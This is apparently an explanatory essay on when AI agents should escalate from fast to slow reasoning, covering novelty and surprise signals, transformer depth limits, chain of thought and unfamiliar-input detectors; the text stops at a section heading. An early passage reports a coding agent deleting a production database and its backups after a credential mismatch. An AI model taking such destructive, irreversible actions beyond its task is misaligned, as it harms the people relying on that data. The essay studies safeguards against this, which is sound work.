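# When AI Agents Should Stop and Check: Triggers for Slower Reasoning under Unfamiliar Inputs and Unexpected Results

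## The parts of an escalation mechanism

An AI agent is a system that acts in steps and observes the result of each action before choosing the next. On most steps, a default that takes little time and computation is enough, such as one pass through a neural network or a short answer with no written-out reasoning. On others, the agent would do better to think longer, run a check or ask a person. An escalation mechanism is whatever moves the agent from the default (the fast path) to one of these slower processes (the slow path). Robots and game-playing programs have had such mechanisms for years. They matter more now that agents built on large language models can change databases, make payments and deploy code.

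Suppose a manager asks an agent that maintains a company's customer database to mark the customers of one closed branch as inactive. The agent writes an update statement and, based on the size of the branch, expects about 200 rows to change. The statement runs without an error, but the database reports 40,000 changed rows. An agent that treats this reply as confirmation that the task is done will move on to the next one, while an agent with a working escalation mechanism will stop, hold back the final commit if the database still allows that, and find out why the count is 200 times higher than expected. The statement may have lacked the filter for the branch, or the company may have merged its branches last month and 40,000 is right.

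The example is invented, but something similar happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The agent assumed this would affect only the test environment, but the deletion erased the production database and the recent backups in nine seconds. Much of this account relies on the founder, Jer Crane, and on an explanation the model wrote afterwards at his request, which is weak evidence of what went on inside it. Crane put more blame on Railway, where a single call could wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation. The agent and Railway may both have been at fault. The mismatch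 was a sign that the agent misunderstood the system, but nothing made it stop before it sent the call, and after that no reaction would have been quick enough.

### Five parts and what passes between them

A language-model agent usually works in a loop. As *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes it, the agent takes in an observation, retrieves what its memory holds on it, proposes an action, validates the proposal, and executes it. An escalation mechanism operates inside this loop.

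| Part | What enters | What leaves | In the database example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path | The task and the latest observation | A proposed action | The agent writes the update in one go |
| Signal | The input, the proposal, or a result beside its prediction | A number or a flag | 40,000 rows against about 200 |
| Decision rule | The signal, the stakes, the cost of checking | "Continue" or "escalate" | Stop if the count is more than double the forecast |
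| Slow path | The problem, its history and the reason for the alarm | A new action, a confirmed old one, or a question for a person | Read the filter again and list the affected rows |
| Return | The outcome of the slow path | Control for the fast path, plus anything worth remembering | Roll back, run the corrected update, see 200, go on |

A trigger combines a signal with a decision rule. The rule is needed because the same signal value can justify stopping in one situation but not in another. Xu describes agents that allow read-only queries with little deliberation but require extra verification or a person's approval for writes, deployments and payments.

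Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, built a small system with all five parts, for navigation puzzles and a simulated robot arm. The fast path is a group of four neural networks that map what the agent observes straight to an action. The signal is a score of the group's uncertainty; for the robot arm, it is the variance among the four proposed movements. The decision rule is a separate learned policy that chooses either one fast action or a plan of short, medium or long range. Its inputs are the score, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, along with the same readings from a few moments earlier. Planning *k* steps ahead takes 0.5*k* units of time and carrying out the plan takes another *k*, while a fast action takes one unit. When the plan is finished, the rule chooses again.

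This arrangement beat every fixed strategy in all five environments. In a box-pushing puzzle, where a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, it took 24.3 units of time on average, against 44.7 for the best fixed strategy and 133 for always taking the fast action. The margin was small in a puzzle with a key and a door (25.1 against 27.2). However, the planner had a perfect model of its surroundings, which favors the slow path. A database agent that stops to think may still get the wrong answer.

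Labiosa and Hanna did not give the decision rule the raw observation, because a learned rule that receives unfamiliar inputs directly can fail on them just as the fast path does. This design choice carries over to other agents, since a language model used to decide whether a strange request needs more thought can fail in the same way.

An escalation mechanism needs separate conditions for returning to normal work. The fast path may repeat the action that triggered the escalation if it regains control too early, while waiting too long leaves the agent following an outdated plan. Labiosa and Hanna let every plan run to its end, which is safe in a static puzzle. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) used the video game Doom, which keeps running while the slow model reasons, so 12 seconds of reasoning uses up 12 seconds of play. In one variant, a plan lasts until the game reports it finished or impossible,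 the player suddenly takes heavy damage, or 45 seconds have passed. Committing to plans this way opened more doors and covered more of the map, but no variant reached the exit in 33 games.

### Three signals that come apart

The alarm in the database example comes from a failed prediction. An agent could also stop because the input is unfamiliar or because it is unsure of its own choice. These three triggers often occur together, but a designer who treats them as the same will build a detector for only one.

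Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, describe a similar confusion in psychology, where researchers use "novelty" and "surprise" interchangeably. Something is novel if it matches nothing in memory, whereas surprise comes from a conflict with an expectation. Ordinary things can therefore be surprising, such as a car door that is still locked just after its owner pressed "unlock". Something can also be novel without being surprising. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, give the example of a kitchen without its fridge, which is a new sight but doesn't surprise someone who knew the fridge was going out for repair.

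Xu and colleagues also give each notion a formula. The novelty of a situation *s* is −log[(*C* + 1)/(*t* + 11)], where *C* counts earlier encounters with *s*, *t* counts all observations so far and 11 is the number of situations in their experiment. Surprise is inversely proportional to *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability of the next situation *s*′ after action *a* in situation *s*, according to the person's model of the world. Only the surprise formula includes an action and a prediction. In the experiment, 12 people learned a route through a set of images, and halfway through the researchers swapped two of the images without warning. The images were familiar by then, so novelty stayed low while surprise rose sharply. The account that best fit the participants' choices was that they used their model of the world mainly to notice unexpected results and seldom to plan ahead.

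Carried over to the database, the three signals separate like this:

- **Unfamiliar input only.** A subsidiary's tables arrive with Hungarian column names, unlike anything the agent has handled. A data dictionary makes the right column plain, and the update changes 200 rows as forecast.
- **Contradicted prediction only.** The table is one the agent updates every week, the statement looked obvious, and 40,000 rows change.
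- **Unsure choice only.** The table is familiar and the agent has run nothing yet, so no result can contradict it. But two date columns fit the manager's request about equally well.

Barto and colleagues caution that if an agent is always predicting something, anything novel will also violate an expectation, so surprise may accompany novelty every time. In software, this depends on which predictions the designer built in. For example, an agent that never forecast a row count has no basis for flagging 40,000 rows as unexpected.

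An agent can detect unfamiliarity and doubt before it acts, but it needs a result to detect a contradicted prediction. If the action can't be undone, that result comes too late, unless the agent can easily get one beforehand. Before a database update, for example, it can count the matching rows or run the update inside a transaction that it can still cancel.

A signal's name can misdescribe what it measures. Bailo's Doom player has a signal called "novelty" that fires when the player has reached *no* new part of the map for 15 seconds, so it measures stalled progress. Confidence scores can also mislead. Bailo compared pairs of right and wrong answers from Laya, a small decision model, and found that the right answer had the higher confidence in 89 percent of pairs. Within a single kind of situation, the figure was 52 percent, close to a coin flip. Laya's confidence was high in fights, where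 it nearly always chose correctly, and low at exits, where it never did. Because the score tracked the kind of situation, it is still useful for deciding when to call in the slow path, but it does not pick out the bad choice among similar ones.

### Unfamiliar inputs, false alarms and misses

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data on which the system was trained or shown to work. Labiosa and Hanna could tell exactly which inputs were out of distribution, because they chose the tasks the fast path learned from. Plaut points out in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that developers of most commercial language models do not release their training data, so users have to rely on uncertainty as a proxy for whether an input is out of distribution.

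Whether an input is unlike the training data also depends on which differences count. Plaut discusses an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. It collected the coin about 95 percent of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent jumped past it and ran to the right-hand wall. Every object on the screen was familiar, and only the arrangement had changed. The agent could not have determined from the training levels whether the coin or the wall was the goal, so it needed to ask rather than think longer about those levels.

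A trigger can fire when the fast path was adequate, which is a false alarm, or fail to fire when the fast path was inadequate, which is a miss. If the company really had merged its branches, stopping at 40,000 rows is a false alarm, though a reasonable one. If the update picks the wrong 200 customers, the row count matches the forecast, so the trigger misses the error. A stricter threshold on the row count reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and no threshold on the count will catch the wrong choice of customers. Both terms depend only on whether the fast path was adequate, so the slow path can still get the answer wrong after a trigger fires correctly.

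### Doubt that a check can remove

The slow path can resolve an agent's doubt only if more information would remove it. Statisticians call this kind of doubt *epistemic*. For example, an agent that does not know which of two date columns records a closure can read the documentation or ask. Doubt that comes from chance in the world itself is *aleatoric*, such as whether the connection will drop in the next second. The agent cannot remove this doubt by thinking or asking. It can only choose an action that is safe if things go wrong, such as an update that cancels itself if the connection fails.

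Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the situation. A coin toss is the textbook example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, similarly argue that a conversational agent given a vague request can reduce its uncertainty if it can ask a clarifying question, but not if it must answer immediately. For an agent, then, uncertainty should count as epistemic only if the agent can do something to reduce it.

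Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to measure separately. A common formula takes several plausible models and splits their total uncertainty into their average individual uncertainty (aleatoric) and the disagreement among them (epistemic). Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the two estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. In puzzles with a fixed list of moves, Labiosa and Hanna's score measures total uncertainty, so it doesn't separate the two either. Four networks that each give left and right equal probability get the same score as two that give left all the probability and two that give right all of it. When every network is evenly split, both moves may be equally good, and planning would waste time.

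In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that two categories of uncertainty are too few and define uncertainty in terms of the agent's decision instead. Uncertainty is the loss the agent expects even if it takes its best action, and the reducible part is the amount by which new information should lower that loss. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the agent has the wrong table, and going ahead is still its best option. If a wrong read wastes a minute and a wrong overwrite wastes eight hours, the expected loss is about a second for the read and nearly ten minutes for the overwrite. Expected loss suits escalation better than probability alone, although someone still has to supply the losses.

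### Fast and slow thinking in people and machines

The popular distinction between a quick, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2 in human thought comes from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The engineering idea is older than the book. Around 1990, Eric Horvitz, and Stuart Russell with Eric Wefald, worked on metareasoning, the study of how an agent should allocate its computation. Its guiding principle is that an agent should keep thinking when the expected gain from a better action outweighs the time and computation needed to find it.

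Designers who borrow from psychology tend not to claim that their systems work like the brain. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* presents SOFAI, an architecture with a separate controller over fast and slow solvers, and states that the design is not meant to mimic the brain. *Know When to Trust the Skill* (2026) borrows the finding that people judge what they have learned more accurately after a short delay, but disclaims any biological fidelity.

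The analogy to fast and slow thinking in people is loose in ways that affect the design. Slower reasoning does not always give better answers. On Bailo's Doom questions, reasoning raised Qwen3.6's accuracy from 0.58 to 0.69 but lowered Gemma 4's from 0.57 to 0.50, largely because Gemma ran out of its text allowance on 199 of 600 questions. Also, people's skills move from slow to fast through practice, without anyone arranging it, whereas Labiosa and Hanna got a similar shift only by retraining the fast path on the planner's actions.

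People also differ from language models in that an unexpected event interrupts what they are doing and draws their attention to the cause. *Novelty Manipulations, Memory Performance, and Predictive Coding* describes this reaction as the surprise response. A language model receives "40,000 rows" as a few more words of input. It may well react to them, but nothing in the loop forces it to stop unless a designer has added a mechanism for that.

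In many language-model agents, the fast and slow paths are the same network, which either answers at once or first writes out its reasoning and takes that text as input before answering. The slow path can therefore repeat an error that the network makes on the fast path.

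## What a fixed amount of computation can and cannot do

When one network serves as both the fast and the slow path, the two differ mainly in how many steps the network can compute in sequence before it answers. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A *forward pass* is one run of the input through the network. In a standard transformer, the design behind most large language models, each forward pass produces one new token. The network turns every input token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from other positions through attention and then processes it. The top layer's output at the last position determines the next token.

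Designers choose a model's number of layers before training, and it stays the same for every token. A 64-layer model uses all 64 layers whether it is finishing the phrase "once upon a" or answering yes or no to whether a contract contradicts itself. A longer input requires more arithmetic, because each position draws information from more positions, but the hardware does this extra work in parallel. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fixed number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another within a pass. Newer designs that activate only part of the network for each token save computation but do not remove this limit.

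The layers within a pass can still favor different answers. *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, from 2024, examined trick questions with an intuitive wrong answer. Early layers tended to favor that answer even when the model went on to give the correct one. The paper describes its evidence as suggestive, but it fits the idea that a hard question needs more of the model's layers than an easy one.

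### LeCun's argument and the reply to it

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman that language models reason primitively because they spend a constant amount of computation on each token. The computation behind an answer is therefore proportional to its length in tokens, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, while people take longer over harder questions.

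Nye and colleagues had made the same observation in 2022, writing that a model working in one pass "cannot adapt the amount of compute" (quoted in Kurtulush, 2026, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*). When they had the model write its intermediate steps in a scratchpad, its accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8 to 20.1 percent. Researchers now call such intermediate text a *chain of thought*. The model makes another full pass for every token in it, and each pass can use the tokens produced by earlier ones.

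This also answers LeCun's argument. Each pass uses a fixed amount of computation, but the number of passes can vary, and a model that writes 5,000 tokens before it answers has run through its layers 5,000 times. His argument therefore applies to an agent that must act on its first token, and much less to one that can reason first. It still has some force, because the model has to learn to write more when a question is harder, and to write something useful.

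Recent progress in mathematics supports the reply. Yuan and colleagues cite a best score of 29.2 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, as a sign that exact reasoning is hard for transformers. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* These models write long reasoning before they answer, so neither score measures what a model can do in one pass.

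### Why one pass is a shallow circuit

Theorists study what one pass can do by comparing it with a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that each take in some bits and output one. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at once, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. Which problems a family can solve depends on how fast its size and depth grow with *n*.

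Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results. The class that matters most here is TC⁰. A problem belongs to it if circuits can solve the problem under these conditions:

- The depth stays constant, however long the input gets.
- The size grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate may have any number of inputs.

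Theorists also require that one simple procedure can generate the circuits for all input lengths, so that nobody can build precomputed answers into them. TC⁰ circuits can count, compare and add long numbers.

A transformer without a chain of thought falls inside TC⁰ because a small circuit of constant depth can simulate it. If the model has *L* layers and stores each number in about log *n* bits, which is enough to give each of *n* positions its own label, then a small constant-depth circuit can replace each operation inside a layer. The most demanding operation is attention, which averages up to *n* numbers and requires MAJORITY gates. Stacking these circuits gives a total depth of *L* times a constant, which does not grow with the input because *L* is fixed.

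*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a result of this kind and suggests a reason for it. Transformers are practical to train at large scale because they process all positions at once, but this parallelism leaves them few steps that can build on the results of earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

### Following a ball under five cups

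Some tasks seem to need steps that wait for one another. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, use a standard example, which is to track five objects through a series of rearrangements. Imagine five cups in a row, with a ball under the cup in place 2. Someone then swaps cups six times:

| Places swapped | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 | 4 and 5 | 2 and 5 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
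|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball is now in place | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The ball ends up in place 1. Whether a swap moves the ball depends on where the ball was just before it. The third swap moves the ball only because the first one put it in place 4. If the first swap had been between places 2 and 3 instead, the ball would have ended up in place 2, even with the other five swaps unchanged.

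When a model writes down the ball's place after each swap, each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next swap, so the model can compute it in one pass at any point in the sequence. If the model must name the final place immediately, its layers have to process the entire sequence of swaps in a single pass.

It doesn't need one layer for each swap, though. Several workers could each take two consecutive swaps and work out where that pair would send a ball from any of the five places. The first pair sends a ball from place 2 to 4, the second from 4 to 2, and the third from 2 to 1. The workers then combine their results two at a time. Six swaps take three rounds this way, and 1,000 swaps take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of swaps, but a circuit of constant depth will still have too few rounds if there are enough swaps.

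A cleverer method might still solve the five-cup problem at constant depth. The problem is among the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows like log *n* and whose gates have at most two inputs. NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰, so a constant-depth method for five cups would make the two classes equal. Most theorists think NC¹ is larger, but nobody has proved it. Constant-depth methods do exist for three or four cups.

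The claim that one pass can't follow five cups thus depends on an unproved assumption. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of *n*. The claim is also about sequences of unlimited length, so it doesn't imply that a 64-layer model must fail at 20 swaps, or at 2,000.

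In 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved, without any such assumption, that a transformer with *L* layers can't carry out a certain chain of *L* dependent lookups if the prompt is long enough. Kurtulush calculated that for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model with 28 layers, the required length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to any prompt that a person or an agent will ever write.

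### What each length of reasoning adds

A chain of thought adds depth because each pass can build on the tokens of the one before. How much depth it adds depends on how the chain's length grows with the input. The table gives the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect. Its two middle rows assume an idealized form of attention.

| Length of the chain of thought for an input of *n* tokens | What the model can solve |
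|---|---|
| None, or about log *n* | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Whatever any computer can compute |

The result in the last row relies on the model simulating a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that moves a head along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The model can't store the tape, so it writes down every move. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. For the cups, a chain whose length is proportional to the number of swaps is enough, as in the example above.

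The first row matters for agents with a tight limit on reasoning tokens. A chain of thought that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length leaves the model inside TC⁰, even though the model is writing out reasoning steps. A cap of a few dozen tokens allows some extra computation, but it may not allow enough to process a long log of events that depend on one another.

### What a model learns is less than what it could represent

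All of these results are about what some setting of the network's weights could do, and training may not find that setting. Kraus and colleagues ask when a model that has learned from short chains of thought will continue correctly on longer ones. They find that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking token positions, a model can be expected to do this only for problems in TC⁰, so the extra power that a chain of thought gives in theory is lost.

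Kraus and colleagues' proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs mostly count how many earlier positions meet some condition. Earlier work had shown that if a C-RASP program can solve a task, an idealized learner trained on long enough examples will also get longer ones right. Kraus and colleagues prove that any problem a C-RASP program can solve with a chain of thought is still in TC⁰. For a problem outside TC⁰, failures on longer examples continue no matter how long the training examples are.

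The theorem assumes a learner that always fits its training examples perfectly and prefers simple solutions, and ordinary training guarantees neither. But the framework's predictions have matched experiments well. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found that on tasks inside C-RASP, models reliably handled inputs much longer than those seen in training, while accuracy on tasks outside it collapsed soon after the training length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account so far. It also shows that even tasks inside C-RASP can require many examples to learn. For two restricted versions of the language, the number needed grows exponentially with the size of the shortest program for the task.

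In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) concludes from the theorem that if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer trained in this way can't learn to evaluate nested expressions of every depth. It instead learns a "mirage" that matches the real rule up to some depth and then departs from it. Wei adds that no finite test can expose a mirage, since a model could pass any finite test using a lookup table. But an agent only receives finite inputs, so a mirage that holds up to 10,000 log entries is good enough for an agent that never sees more than 5,000. Relying on a mirage is still risky because nobody knows where it stops matching the real rule.

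Kraus and colleagues also found that they could avoid the barrier they had identified by changing how the model writes its reasoning. In a long chain, the model tends to lose its place when it has to copy or look up an item by position, and to pick an outdated entry when the same variable appears many times. They therefore give each position a unique marker, which they call a signpost, and record each change as an old value and a new one. Under the same theory, a model with an unlimited supply of signposts can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length. Real vocabularies can supply only a finite number of signposts, but real context windows also limit how many positions need one.

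The experiments used small transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of up to 30 or 50 items and tested on sequences up to twice as long. When the task was to track five objects, models using signposts worked on sequences up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results further. When the task was to decide whether a string has an even number of ones, a plain chain of thought failed beyond the training length, while one that recorded changes worked up to twice that length.

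The remedies also helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to state, without any reasoning, the final value of some variables in a piece of code. All three did much better when comments gave the old and new value at each assignment. This is useful for agents because an agent's log can record "status of branch 12: active → inactive" just as easily as "updated branch 12".

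### An experiment on serial depth

The theory leaves open whether any of this matters at ordinary lengths. Kurtulush tested that on three open models (Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion). Each model answered the same questions under two conditions, one where it had to answer directly, usually within 32 tokens, and one where it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. The questions came from five standard benchmarks, with 800 from each except HumanEval, a programming test that has only 164.

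On the two mathematics benchmarks, reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 39.9 to 93.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which mostly test knowledge, the gain was at most 4.6 points. On HumanEval, reasoning raised the largest model's score by 23 points but lowered the smallest model's by 29, and Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop.

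More telling than these averages is what happened within each benchmark. Kurtulush sorted the problems by the number of dependent steps they seemed to need, counting calculator steps for GSM8K and equations for MATH, a set of harder problems. These are the percentages of correct answers for the 32-billion model:

| Benchmark and condition | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
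| GSM8K, direct answer | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| MATH, direct answer | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, with reasoning | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

Accuracy with reasoning barely changed on longer problems. It should have dropped steeply too if those problems were simply harder in every way. Memorized answers don't explain the result well either, because reasoning still added 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems.

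The experiment has several weaknesses. It comes from a single-author preprint, and its step counts are rough. Only 14 of the GSM8K problems had seven or more steps. A second model also labeled each problem by the kind of computation it needs, and it often disagreed with Kurtulush's labels. The agreement score was 0.29, below the planned 0.7. Kurtulush predicted that reasoning would hurt performance on the knowledge benchmarks, but it didn't. Direct answers could take up to 32 passes, one for each token, so the experiment did not strictly test a single pass. The two conditions also differ in both total computation and whether the model can write down intermediate results, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

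That last problem matters little to an agent designer. Whatever the cause, without written reasoning these models became much less reliable as the number of dependent steps grew. This happened at four to six steps, far below any length at which the theorems apply.

### Pauses, loops and learned stopping

The simplest way to give a model more computation without having it write text is to add filler tokens, such as a row of dots, before it answers. Some researchers train special *pause tokens* for this purpose. Each extra token gives the network another position in which to store and process information. But because the filler is known in advance, the network can process all the positions in parallel, and the number of layers between question and answer stays the same.

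*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ if the amount of filler can grow as any fixed power of the input length and the precision of the numbers also grows with the input. Filler has improved results on a variety of tasks in practice, but it does not let a model solve problems outside TC⁰. If the usual assumption is right, such filler therefore cannot let one model follow five cups through sequences of every length.

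A looped transformer gains depth by running the same block of layers over its own output several times before it produces a token. Svete and colleagues show that a number of loops proportional to log *n* takes the model from TC⁰ to TC¹, whose circuits can have depth proportional to log *n*. That is enough depth for the cups example, because each loop can do one round of combining pairs.

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, treat a computation as a diagram of small steps connected by arrows. A loop can carry out all the steps at one level of the diagram together, while a chain of thought takes them one at a time. For 1,000 swaps, this means about ten loops or about 1,000 written entries. Each loop has to process the whole input again, but Xu and Sato argue that the delay is comparable because hardware handles such parallel work well. Written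 reasoning, however, lets the model choose tokens at random and so estimate quantities by sampling, which a loop without randomness can't do. It also leaves a text that a person or a later step can check.

A looped network still needs a rule for how many loops to run. In 2016, Alex Graves proposed *adaptive computation time*, in which the network learns when to stop. After every step it produces a number between 0 and 1, and it stops when these numbers add up to nearly 1. The result is an average over the steps, weighted by the same numbers. Training adds a small penalty for every step, the *ponder cost*, so that the network does not run forever. *PonderNet*, which Andrea Banino, Jan Balaguer and Charles Blundell introduced in 2021, treats the number as the probability of stopping at that step. It trains the network on its expected error over all possible stopping points and pushes the stopping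 times toward a distribution the designer chooses.

Learned stopping is a trigger inside the network. The halting number is its signal, and its decision rule is to stop when the running total reaches a threshold. Learned stopping should make the network take more steps on harder inputs, but whether it does so on inputs harder than those in training has to be tested.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, tested adaptive computation time on the task of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. The models could pass information along only one link per step, so a path of eight links took eight steps. All were trained on paths of up to five links. Chen's looped model, with the number of steps set from outside, was right every time on paths of up to eight links. The model that chose its own stopping point solved paths of six links but was at chance from eight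 onward. It averaged about 3 steps for one link and only about 4.5 for eight to twelve links, so it stopped too early on the longer paths.

The step counts are an imperfect measure because a point in the network that has stopped can still pass on information from its neighbors' earlier work. Both models were also tiny, and Chen did not include PonderNet in the comparison, though its developers reported that it did well on problems beyond its training range. Setting the number of steps from outside isn't a full solution, because Chen's main model fell to chance at ten links however many steps it had. A wider version got past that point.

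Training a system to give a good verdict early can teach it a shortcut in place of the real computation, which also matters for triggers. In the same work, Chen tried rewarding the model for a right answer after every step instead of only at the end. On paths of twelve links, models trained this way were right 65 to 69 percent of the time after a single step, before they could have had any information about the path. They had probably learned to guess from surface features, such as the total number of links in the network. These models then failed on paths of ten links even with plenty of steps, while a model of the same width rewarded only at the end got 84 percent right.

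### Contradictions that a cheap trigger misses

A trigger is only useful if it takes much less computation than the slow path, so designers often give it a single pass or less. One pass is enough for many purposes. It can compare the model's internal representation of an input with stored examples and produce a novelty score, as embedding-based detectors do. It can emit the token that starts reasoning, as in models trained to choose whether to think. It can also easily detect that 40,000 rows is far more than 200, because both numbers are in its input.

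Other contradictions only appear after a lot of work. Suppose a company rotates its live database among five servers, and the maintenance log records the same six swaps as in the cup example. The live database started on server 2. An agent has instructions to wipe server 1, which an old status page lists as a spare. After the six swaps, the live database is on server 1, but no single line of the log shows this. The request is routine, every line has a familiar form, and the agent may be quite sure of its next command. The agent could wipe the live database without a novelty score or a confidence score triggering an alarm.

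A good model might detect the problem in one pass with six swaps, but it can't be relied on to do so with 200. Finding the contradiction takes the same chain of dependent steps that the fast path skipped. A trigger with no more depth than the fast path is therefore likely to miss the cases where the fast path fails for lack of depth.

One objection is that a trigger only needs to recognize the kind of problem that takes many steps, which can be much easier than finding the contradiction. Counting the swaps in a log is well within TC⁰, and so is a rule that escalates whenever a decision depends on more than five of them. Kurtulush's results suggest that such a rule could work, since a rough count of steps was enough to predict where direct answers would fail. But the rule would raise false alarms, because most long logs contain no contradiction. It also works only if the input shows how long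 the computation is. A short question such as "is this server still in use?" may depend on a long history that it doesn't mention, and Chen's self-stopping model shows that a learned signal can fail to reflect extra depth even when the input contains the whole problem.

Making the contradiction detectable with little computation is often better. If the agent writes "live database: server 4 → server 5" after the relevant swap and keeps that entry current, it spreads the work of tracking over many earlier passes. When the order to wipe server 1 arrives, the trigger only has to compare the command's target with the latest entry. An ordinary program that replays the log would do the same job more reliably. Both methods require the designer to know in advance which facts to track. If an error involves a fact that nobody thought to track, a trigger that uses little computation will miss it, and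 only a check that runs regardless of the trigger can catch it before the agent acts.

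## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One kind of check compares a new input with inputs the agent has handled before. It can run before the agent acts, and nobody has to know in advance which fact will matter. Suppose the operator of the customer database agent has a log of 200 requests that the agent carried out correctly. A detector built on this log has four parts. The *reference data* are the inputs that count as familiar, here the 200 requests. The *representation* turns each request into a list of numbers, usually by running it through a neural network and reading the activity of one layer. The *score* is a single number computed by comparing the new request's numbers with those of the reference data, and it is higher for less familiar requests. If the score exceeds the *threshold*, the agent escalates.

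Mistakes in the log or the representation carry through to the score. If the log contains a botched request, similar requests will count as familiar. The score also can't reflect details that the representation leaves out. For example, a representation that captures only the topic of a request gives nearly the same numbers to "mark these customers as inactive" and "mark these customers as active".

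### Four common scores

In the table, *p*(*y*) is the probability that the agent's network gives to action *y* for the new input, and *h* is the input's representation.

| Score | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 1 − max *p*(*y*) | No single action gets most of the probability |
| Ensemble disagreement | *H*(average *p*) − average *H*(*p*) | Separately trained networks favor different actions |
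| Mahalanobis distance | √[(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)] | *h* is far from the reference average, given the usual spread |
| Similarity to the nearest stored example | 1 − max cos(*h*, *hᵢ*) | No stored *hᵢ* points in nearly the same direction as *h* |

*H* stands for entropy, −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. Subtracting the networks' average entropy leaves only the disagreement between them. Two networks that are certain of opposite actions score 0.69, while two that each split their probability evenly between those actions score zero. Labiosa and Hanna's puzzle score could not distinguish these cases.

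Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the average (*μ*) in units of the usual variation, which the covariance matrix *Σ* records. Suppose the representation has just two uncorrelated numbers, the tables a request touches (average 2, standard deviation 0.5) and its length in words (average 60, standard deviation 20). A 60-word request that touches four tables has a distance of 4. A 100-word request that touches two tables has a distance of only 2, even though 40 extra words looks like a bigger difference than two extra tables. When the reference data form several clumps, such as reads and writes, designers fit a separate average and spread for each clump.

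The nearest-example score doesn't require the data to have a particular shape, so it works well for rare but legitimate kinds of request. However, a single odd entry in the store makes every input close to it look familiar. AESOP, a monitor for robots, applies this score to language-model representations as a first stage.

The first two scores use reference data only to set the threshold. They rely on the network becoming less confident, or the networks' outputs diverging, when an input is unfamiliar. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that either will happen.

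### What a 95th-percentile threshold guarantees

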